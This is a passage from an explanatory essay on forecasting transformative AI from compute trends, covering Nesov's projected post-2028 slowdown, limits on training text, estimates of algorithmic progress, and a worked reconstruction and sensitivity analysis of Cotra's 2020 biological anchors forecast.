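Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes a more careful version of the affordability argument, in which growth slows but continues. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The system planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips and a combined speed of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Speed would therefore grow roughly 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. This rate is lower than Epoch AI's fivefold largely because Nesov held the length of a training run fixed at three and a half months. Dividing five by the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length gives almost the same rate as his.

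The cost of such a machine was rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become much more capable by then. If spending stops growing after the 2028 machine, compute will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. After that, compute would grow only as prices fall. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

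Power requirements make the fast phase look equally hard to prolong. By Nesov's figures, a single developer's site grows from about one gigawatt in 2026 to five in 2028. Two more fivefold increases would require 125 gigawatts in 2032, more than all the world's AI computing draws today. He later noted that announced projects pointed to two gigawatts in 2028 rather than five.

In the comments on the post, several readers thought the slow phase was too slow. One pointed to Nvidia's large profit margins on its chips, which competition could remove. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60 percent of the cost of a training system, so removing them shortens the 22 years by fewer than 3. Another reader estimated growth from supply. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year. Nesov accepted a similar rate, which he reached by letting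 spending grow 1.1-fold a year, because the largest technology companies now spend three to four times as much as the largest projects of the dot-com boom did. With this change, the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045.

An objection from the other side is that the rate of 1.4 might depend on rising spending. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so if sales stop growing, chips may stop improving too. Nesov granted that this would deepen the slowdown but saw no clear sign of it in recent price trends. He used the long historical trend in price-performance as an anchor because it had always been hard to predict specifically what would keep it going.

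The whole calculation also depends on AI having no transformative commercial success before about 2029. Nesov didn't particularly expect this condition to hold, but he couldn't rule it out. Evidence since then makes it somewhat less likely to hold. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in twelve months to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled again in the following quarter. Income on that scale makes a $140 billion machine in 2028 easier to imagine. But it doesn't come close to paying for a $770 billion machine, so revenue would have to keep growing exceptionally fast to postpone the slowdown by even two years.

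### From 2026 to 2056

If compute grows at Nesov's two rates, 3.55-fold a year until 2028 and 1.4-fold a year for the remaining 28 years, the total increase over thirty years is 3.55² × 1.4²⁸, or about 160,000-fold. If fast growth lasts until 2036 instead, the increase is 3.55¹⁰ × 1.4²⁰, or about 270 million-fold. The table adds other cases.

| Fast growth ends in | Yearly growth afterwards | Compute in 2056, relative to 2026 |
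|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4-fold | 24,000 |
| 2028 | 1.2-fold | 2,100 |
| **2028** | **1.4-fold** | **160,000** |
| 2028 | 1.55-fold | 2.7 million |
| **2036** | **1.4-fold** | **270 million** |
| never | none | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

The two cases in bold differ only in the date of the slowdown. Each extra year of fast growth multiplies the final figure by about 2.5, and eight extra years multiply it by 1,700. At the slow rate, growing by a factor of 1,700 takes 22 years. If a forecast's threshold lies just above the lower result, the predicted date could therefore be in the mid-2030s or after 2056, depending only on when the slowdown is assumed to happen.

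The growth rate after the slowdown matters almost as much, because it applies for so long. Raising it from 1.2-fold to 1.55-fold multiplies the result by about 1,300. Both rates lie within the range that participants in Nesov's discussion thought possible for some part of the hardware trend, and a forecaster in 2026 has little evidence about which better fits the 2040s.

The cases aren't equally plausible, however. If the cost of a training system keeps rising 2.35-fold a year, the fast case requires a system costing about $130 trillion in 2036, roughly six times the American GDP that Lohn and Musser used. Compute can grow that much only if chips become cheaper far more quickly than they have, or if the economy grows enormously. Carey similarly concluded in 2018 that a much faster trend could last more than about a decade only if economic output grew tenfold or more each year, and that AI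 itself would be the most likely cause of such growth. Using the fast case to predict when transformative AI will arrive therefore comes close to assuming that it has already arrived.

Cotra had to choose the same inputs for her 2020 forecast, including a date at which spending would stop racing ahead of the economy.

### How much text is left

More compute helps ordinary training only if the developer has enough text. Under Hoffmann's split, the text required grows with the square root of compute, so 160,000 times the compute requires 400 times the text. Nesov estimated that the 2026 machine could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In the slow case, the 2056 figure is 6 × 10³² FLOP, and at 20 tokens per parameter the compute-optimal training set would contain about 46,000 trillion tokens. The unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before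 2023.

The shortage comes much sooner than 2056. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) projected that developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Nesov argued that mixtures of experts, the design many leading models now use, need even more text. In these models, each token passes through only a small part of the network. They need less compute to reach a given loss, but they train best on more tokens per active parameter, about six times as many when one thirty-second of the network is active. He estimated that such a model would need 400 trillion tokens in 2026 and 1,400 trillion in 2028. Two developers that disclosed their training sets in 2025 had used 36 trillion and 40 trillion.

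Developers can train on the same text more than once. In 2023 experiments that Nesov cites, training on the same text up to about five times worked nearly as well as training on an equal total of new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Forty trillion tokens used five times count as 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 model would ideally use. But the experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. One reader objected that datasets of tens of trillions may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, which would make further repetition less useful.

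In a formula like Hoffmann's, a shortage of text raises the loss through the data term, which a larger model can't reduce. With 200 trillion tokens, that term is only about 0.04 in Hoffmann's printed formula and 0.01 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, so more text could hardly lower the loss any further. The small remainder may still matter, because it probably includes facts and skills so rare that they appear only once in many billions of tokens, and a model learns them only by training on more text. These estimates also apply the formulas far outside their tested range and assume that the additional text is as good as the text already used.

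### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse, so developers need a way to select the good output. In mathematics and programming, a program can do this by checking the proof or running the code. A participant in Nesov's discussion described a cycle that could follow, in which a model attempts each problem many times, the developer keeps the correct solutions, and the next model trains on them and so starts out more capable. It is not known whether the models would keep improving or level off after a few rounds. Outside such fields, checking the output may require real experiments, which are slower and more expensive.

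Reinforcement learning, the newer kind of training that rewards correct answers and working programs, uses the checks directly. Good tasks with reliable tests then become the scarce input, and the developer can use large amounts of compute without any new human-written text.

Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning could replace growth in ordinary training. He cited experiments by Yue and colleagues that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Reinforcement learning seemed to make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, without giving it new abilities. If that holds at larger scale, the limited supply of text will still cap the final result. But Nesov also noted that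 AlphaZero, a game-playing system, had gained new abilities from reinforcement learning with enough compute, and he expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

Performance has at least not levelled off since then. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training improved by 6 points a year. These gains don't show whether the new training creates abilities or only draws out existing ones, because greater reliability alone would also raise the scores. But they do mean that forecasters can't assume extra compute stops being useful once fresh human text runs out. The fitted curves track only loss on text, so they can't be used to estimate what another factor of 2,000 in compute, used for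 reinforcement learning, would achieve.

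## Counting better methods as extra compute

Effective compute combines physical compute with the gain from better methods, so a forecaster must project both. To measure the gain, researchers fix a level of performance and track how fast the least compute used by any training run to reach it falls from year to year.

Researchers usually report the rate of improvement as a halving time. If the compute required for the same performance halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. A halving time of 8 months gives about a 2.8-fold gain each year (2^1.5), and 16 months gives about 1.7-fold (2^0.75). Over thirty years, these rates compound to about 35 trillion-fold and 6 million-fold.

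### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the gain in image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1 percent of ImageNet photographs. They trained public versions of later networks until each matched AlexNet, and counted the FLOP used. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half the compute. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed even slower progress in her 2020 report.

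The figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The rate of improvement also depends on the task. In translation, a transformer from 2017 matched a network from 2014 with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved about every six months. Estimates differ even for ImageNet, where *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later statistical estimate of 9 months, with a range from 4 to 25.

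Hernandez and Brown also defined effective compute as the compute that developers would have needed to reach today's results by enlarging the base year's models, with more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute that OpenAI had reported for 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold improvement in methods to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

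### Estimates for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula to models from 2012 to 2023, with each parameter and each token counting for more every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range from 4.5 to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.4, much like the twofold to sixfold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Extended from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The researchers warned that they had not directly observed a gain of that size, or even of 10,000-fold, in their data.

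Benchmarks make such long comparisons difficult, because a test that is hard enough for new models gives old ones a score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Each model receives a single number for its capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

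Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since every model in a family used the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without better methods, a developer would need about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)) to get the same improvement.

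The range around this estimate runs from 1 to 50, mostly because the Llama families give different values of k. Two of them imply fourfold and fivefold progress a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their time, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It uses models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index that averages ten tests. For each of twelve scores on the index, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute used to reach that score. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year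 on an average of the lines with weights chosen by judgement.

The individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some rested on only two models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic thought this spread was a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training had produced the high result. Removing them left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. He forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the next year. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall overall, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

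Patel and Han (2026) measured a slower rate in a controlled experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text collections cut the compute required 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying those gains would give 44-fold, but switching from the oldest recipe and text to the newest cut compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

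### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Target | Period | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score, most capable models | to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Index score, cheapest model to reach it | 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold | 2 to 200 |
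| Patel and Han | Easy tests, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

MIRI measured catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a result falls after somebody has achieved it. A forecast of transformative AI has to estimate the compute for a result that nobody has achieved. Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation can't take a developer past the best existing model. MIRI's rate is therefore too high for step 3 of a long forecast, and MIRI presents it only as a rate of catching up.

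Estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures of about three- to fourfold a year and finds that one concerns the cost of running a finished model. The post attributes most of that gain to distillation.

The difficulty of the target could also matter. Hernandez and Brown expected it to, but when they repeated their measurement with a more accurate network as the target, the halving time only changed from 16 months to 17. For language models, difficulty does seem to matter, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was larger at the harder loss target.

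Another problem is that the 2024 statistical estimate assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. If the developers with the best methods also tend to train the largest models, the fit can't properly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the 2024 estimate up to nine times too fast, an objection that Epoch AI's review calls potentially devastating.

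Anson Ho, who wrote that review and was the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 study, guesses that the current rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. His guess covers all stages of training, including the newer training that produces reasoning models. For a thirty-year forecast, a rate between twofold and sixfold a year is probably a better starting point, because it comes from longer records or from the most capable models. Whether that rate can last depends on where the gains came from.

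Better data seems to account for much of algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, before Patel and Han ran their experiment, though he saw signs that new architectures and optimizers were starting to contribute more. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared are selected from Common Crawl, and developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text by selection for thirty years. Better data may also help large models less, because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

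### Gains that grow with compute

Treating a new method as a fixed multiplier assumes that it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a power law to each. With C as the compute in FLOP, the loss above the floor was

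Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute a transformer needs to match a given LSTM. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. This ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, so no single number can describe the transformer's advantage.

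Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much all the changes between 2012 and 2023 were worth for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. The shares in the last column are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
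| All smaller changes together | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360-fold** | **100%** |

The total gain is about 2.1-fold a year, and two changes account for 88 percent of it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions would give a gain of perhaps 20-fold. The gains from the smaller changes also overlapped. Undoing four of them one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but undoing all four at once showed only 1.33-fold.

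These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes account for most of the total in either case. The total also leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, which may partly explain why it differs from the 2024 study's figure of 22,000-fold.

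If most of the gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

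This risks counting the same gain twice. A forecaster who fits the loss curve to transformers in step 1 has already included their steeper slope. Part of the historical rate in step 3 comes from that slope, because growing budgets increased the transformer's lead over older networks. Applying the full historical rate to the transformer curve is justified only if developers find further methods with steeper slopes.

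It also means that gains from methods may slow when growth in compute does. While compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, a lead that grows with the 0.28 power of compute grew 1.48-fold a year. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, as in Nesov's slow phase, the lead grows 1.1-fold a year. Slower growth in compute could also delay new discoveries. Researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In a small experiment, a method with a steeper slope may look no better than the old one, or even worse.

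### Whether past changes of method are already in the trend

Both the transformer and Hoffmann's split fall between 2012 and 2023, so any rate measured over that period includes them. A forecaster who extends the rate therefore assumes more changes of the same size. Extending the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues to thirty years shows how much depends on that assumption. A gain of 3,360-fold every eleven years would compound to about 4 billion-fold, while the smaller changes alone, at 2.6-fold every eleven years, would compound to only about 14-fold.

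This is a good reply to the objection that scaling forecasts ignore new paradigms. The forecast includes them at their past frequency, but that frequency is poorly known because the record contains only one change as large as the transformer. If such changes arrive at random, once every eleven years on average, there is a 24 percent chance of at most one in thirty years and a 14 percent chance of at least five. If each were equivalent to 352 times more compute, the difference between one and five would be ten orders of magnitude, which a smooth yearly rate does not show.

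Reasoning models are a small test of whether a trend can continue when methods change. Ho and colleagues took the capability scores available in September 2024, just before the first of these models appeared, and extended the trend by a year. They deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, yet the forecast was only slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so progress stayed near the old trend partly because of a new training signal.

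Over a longer span of the same data, however, Ho and colleagues found that capability had grown about twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as before. The acceleration began some months before reasoning models appeared, and their detection method also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. It's therefore unclear whether reasoning models continued the old trend or helped to start a faster one.

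### Results that the old method could not reach

A multiplier compares the compute that two methods need for the same result, so it exists only if both can reach that result. Suppose an old method's loss levels off at 2.0 and a new method's at 1.8, but both otherwise follow the same power law with an exponent of 0.1.

| Target loss | Compute saved by the new method |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6-fold |
| 2.1 | 59,000-fold |
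| 2.01 | 17 trillion-fold |
| 1.9 | undefined, since the old method never gets there |

Measured at a loss of 3.0, the new method would be a useful but ordinary improvement. At 1.9, it reaches a loss that the old method can't reach however much compute it uses, so the improvement can't be expressed as an amount of effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues note in their definitions that the old method would need infinite compute in this case.

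Measured trends also tend to leave out the gain from achieving something for the first time. Hernandez and Brown's record begins with AlexNet, so it omits AlexNet's own advantage over earlier methods. They thought such first successes probably account for more of the progress than the later savings they could measure. They gave the example of Go, where enlarging an earlier game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody ran that experiment, so measured trends don't include the saving.

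Some inventions matter because they let developers use more compute. Patel and Han point out that much research on models has gone into keeping very large training runs stable and fitting them into chip memory. These inventions save little or no compute in a small experiment. Their benefit appears in the growth of physical compute. Forecasters project that growth from budgets and chip prices, assuming that methods for using the extra chips will be available when needed.

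## From compute to a date: the biological anchors forecast of 2020

Projections of budgets, chip prices and better methods show how much effective compute developers may have in a given year. To forecast a date for transformative AI, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much compute it would take to train. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) spent most of her effort on this estimate, assuming the methods of 2020. She then estimated when a developer could afford the training as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and methods improved.

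In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her calculation gives only the year in which somebody could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. She used that year as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, knowing that it could arrive sooner by a cheaper route and that a shortage of data or training environments could delay it.

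### A formula for training compute

Four of her six estimates rest on one formula:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. A language model processes three or four words per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of samples the model must train on. H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time when the model's task is to predict the next word, but might take years if the task were to run a company.

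Cotra based F on the brain. Each of its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, fires about once a second, and she counted each firing as one to ten FLOP. Her central estimate for the whole brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones at first (she compared cameras with eyes). A transformative model wouldn't need every ability a person has, but she judged that this only partly offset the inefficiency, so she set F ten times higher than her brain estimate, at 10¹⁶.

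To get P from F, she looked at existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. At human speed, a model might run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Together these ranges allow from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

The number of samples grows less than proportionally with the number of parameters. In one of Cotra's examples, α is 0.8 and K is 1,700, so a model with ten times the parameters needs 6.3 times the samples. The example is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. It would be smaller than a mouse's brain, with about 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and its horizon would be one hour. Training it would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ samples at 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per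 dollar, that would cost about $200 million, which Cotra thought was enough to explain why nobody had trained one.

### Horizon length

She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought any value from one second to several years plausible.

The case for a long horizon starts from how much experience the usual training methods require. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a professional player trains for a few years. A model that could take over a wide range of jobs, or speed up research by much more than tenfold, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning procedure that efficient by hand. They would probably have to train a model to find one, as natural selection found the human one. Each test of a candidate in evolution took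 a generation, which lasted months or years, so a single training sample might have to be that long too.

The horizon could be shorter for several reasons. Human supervisors can reward behaviour that usually turns out well, without waiting for the outcome. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those steps. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match takes about twenty.

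A toy calculation in the report shows how much depends on this last possibility. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent, and nobody in 2020 had evidence that could settle which was closer to the truth.

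Cotra therefore kept three separate estimates, with horizons centred on about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. For the 9-hour horizon, the central values give 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her median was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of that. She used a wide probability distribution for every input, and multiplying their central values doesn't exactly reproduce the median of the result.

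### The six anchors

These three estimates are the neural network anchors. The other three start from different biological quantities.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, samples of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
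| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person takes in. Much of the resulting distribution was still within what companies could already afford. She reasoned that if such a cheap training run could transform the economy, some company would probably have done it, or would at least be making a lot of money from something similar. So she ruled out every requirement below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and discounted those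 up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10²⁸, but it hardly changed the anchors that required more compute.

The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. A model with that many adjustable numbers would need far fewer samples. Cotra was sceptical, because the same reasoning implies that the video-game learner would cost less than $3 million, and researchers had tried to build such learners without much success.

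The evolution anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds of animal evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The second figure assumes that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Cotra gave a 90 percent probability that this much compute or less would be enough. On her estimate, AlphaStar had used less compute than all animal brains together perform in one second, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* disputes that evolution provides such an upper bound. Evolution searched a space that contained human intelligence, but nobody knows how to specify a space of algorithms that contains something equivalent and that a computer could search efficiently.

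She combined the anchors in a weighted mixture, which is like drawing an anchor at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then drawing a requirement from that anchor's distribution. The result spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Its median is close to the medium-horizon anchor's median, because the three anchors with the lowest compute requirements have 35 percent of the weight between them, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30 percent brings the total to 50.

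A mixture is appropriate if the anchors are rival hypotheses and one of them is roughly right. Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* discuss other ways to combine the anchors. If each anchor were a condition developers had to meet, the requirement would be the largest of the six. If the anchors were independent measurements of one quantity, the standard method would be to average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Averaging a short-horizon estimate of 10³¹ with an equally precise long-horizon estimate of 10³⁸ gives a narrow peak between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵, a range that is not especially likely under either hypothesis, whereas a mixture would still show the disagreement between them.

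### From a requirement to a year

Epoch AI summarised the remaining assumptions in 2022. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by around six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run reaches about $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to one percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Better methods halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The total reduction from better methods is limited to between 100-fold, for the anchors that need the least compute, and 100,000-fold, for the evolution anchor.

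As a worked example, the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and this requirement halves every two years until it has fallen 1,000-fold. Suppose a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the largest economy produced $21 trillion that year and grows by 3 percent annually.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
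| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| **2044** | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $430 billion | **3.3 × 10³¹** | **3.0 × 10³¹** |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

A brain-sized model becomes affordable in 2044. The same calculation gives 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon, 2043 for the genome anchor and 2063 for the long horizon. The evolution anchor does not become affordable this century.

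This version lets every trend run at full speed and then stop abruptly. In the original, the trends slow down gradually as they near their limits, which makes the dates several years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She thought the reasons to expect an earlier or a later date roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. Her most aggressive plausible median was 2040 and her most conservative was 2080. (By 2026, Astral Codex Ten no longer found a date around the 2050s plausible.)

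### One or two inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the report has many parts but its result depends on only one or two. The simplified calculation can test this. Each row below changes only one input of the medium-horizon example.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | 9 hours | 30 seconds | 2035 |
| | | 1 year | 2067 |
| Brain's FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 2038 |
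| | | 10¹⁶ | 2058 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 2039 |
| | | 3.5 years | 2052 |
| Limit on spending | 1% of GDP | 10% | 2043 |
| | | 0.1% | 2052 |

The criticism is largely right. Horizon length alone moves the date by more than thirty years, and it has the least evidence of any input. The brain estimate has the second-largest effect because raising it increases both the FLOP per second and the number of parameters, and more parameters need more training samples. A tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes a 63-fold error in the compute requirement. Several of the report's other careful estimates hardly matter by comparison.

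The table leaves out the rate at which methods improve, which can matter as much. Doubling that rate doesn't change the 2044 date as long as the total gain can't exceed 1,000-fold. But if the requirement halved every 8.4 months without limit, as the 2024 statistical estimate for language models would imply, the date would be 2034. The date therefore depends heavily on the limit, although the discussion of it is far shorter than the discussion of the brain.

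Cotra knew that this half of the forecast was weaker. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her calling the figures for prices, spending and progress "much more tentative and unstable" than the anchors and inviting readers to substitute their own. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares some of these figures with later forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had no question about the most influential input, the compute needed with 2020 methods, which includes the horizon length, so that input has had the least outside checking.

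### What the report says about other methods

The fourth part of the report has a section on how transformative AI might arrive by a different path, including a kind of AI that doesn't descend from machine learning. Karnofsky quotes the section at length in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he answers Yudkowsky's charge that Cotra had assumed today's methods. Epoch AI's summary lists new paradigms, such as computing with light, among the things the report ignores, which is too strong, at least for new ways of building AI.

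She argues there that training one very large model is one of many routes to transformative AI. By the time that route becomes affordable, somebody may have taken it or any cheaper one. So if the calculation for the large model is correct, the true chance of transformative AI by each year should be higher than the calculated one. On this reading, the forecast is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives, and an unforeseen method can only make it arrive earlier.

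Other simplifications push the other way. The calculation ignores the time needed to assemble data, test a model or satisfy regulators. She expected it to overstate the probability for a year as close as 2025, when such delays would matter most, and to understate it for a year like 2075, by which time researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path". For the years in between, she treated the result as a rough central estimate, but admitted that this judgement rested on many considerations she hadn't separated.

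The forecast's numbers only partly account for new methods. The halving times include steady improvement. Cotra also discussed breakthroughs that would make an impossibly expensive task feasible, but she left them out of the scenario, given a 10 percent probability, in which the requirement exceeds even the evolution anchor. She assumed that in this scenario transformative AI will not arrive this century.

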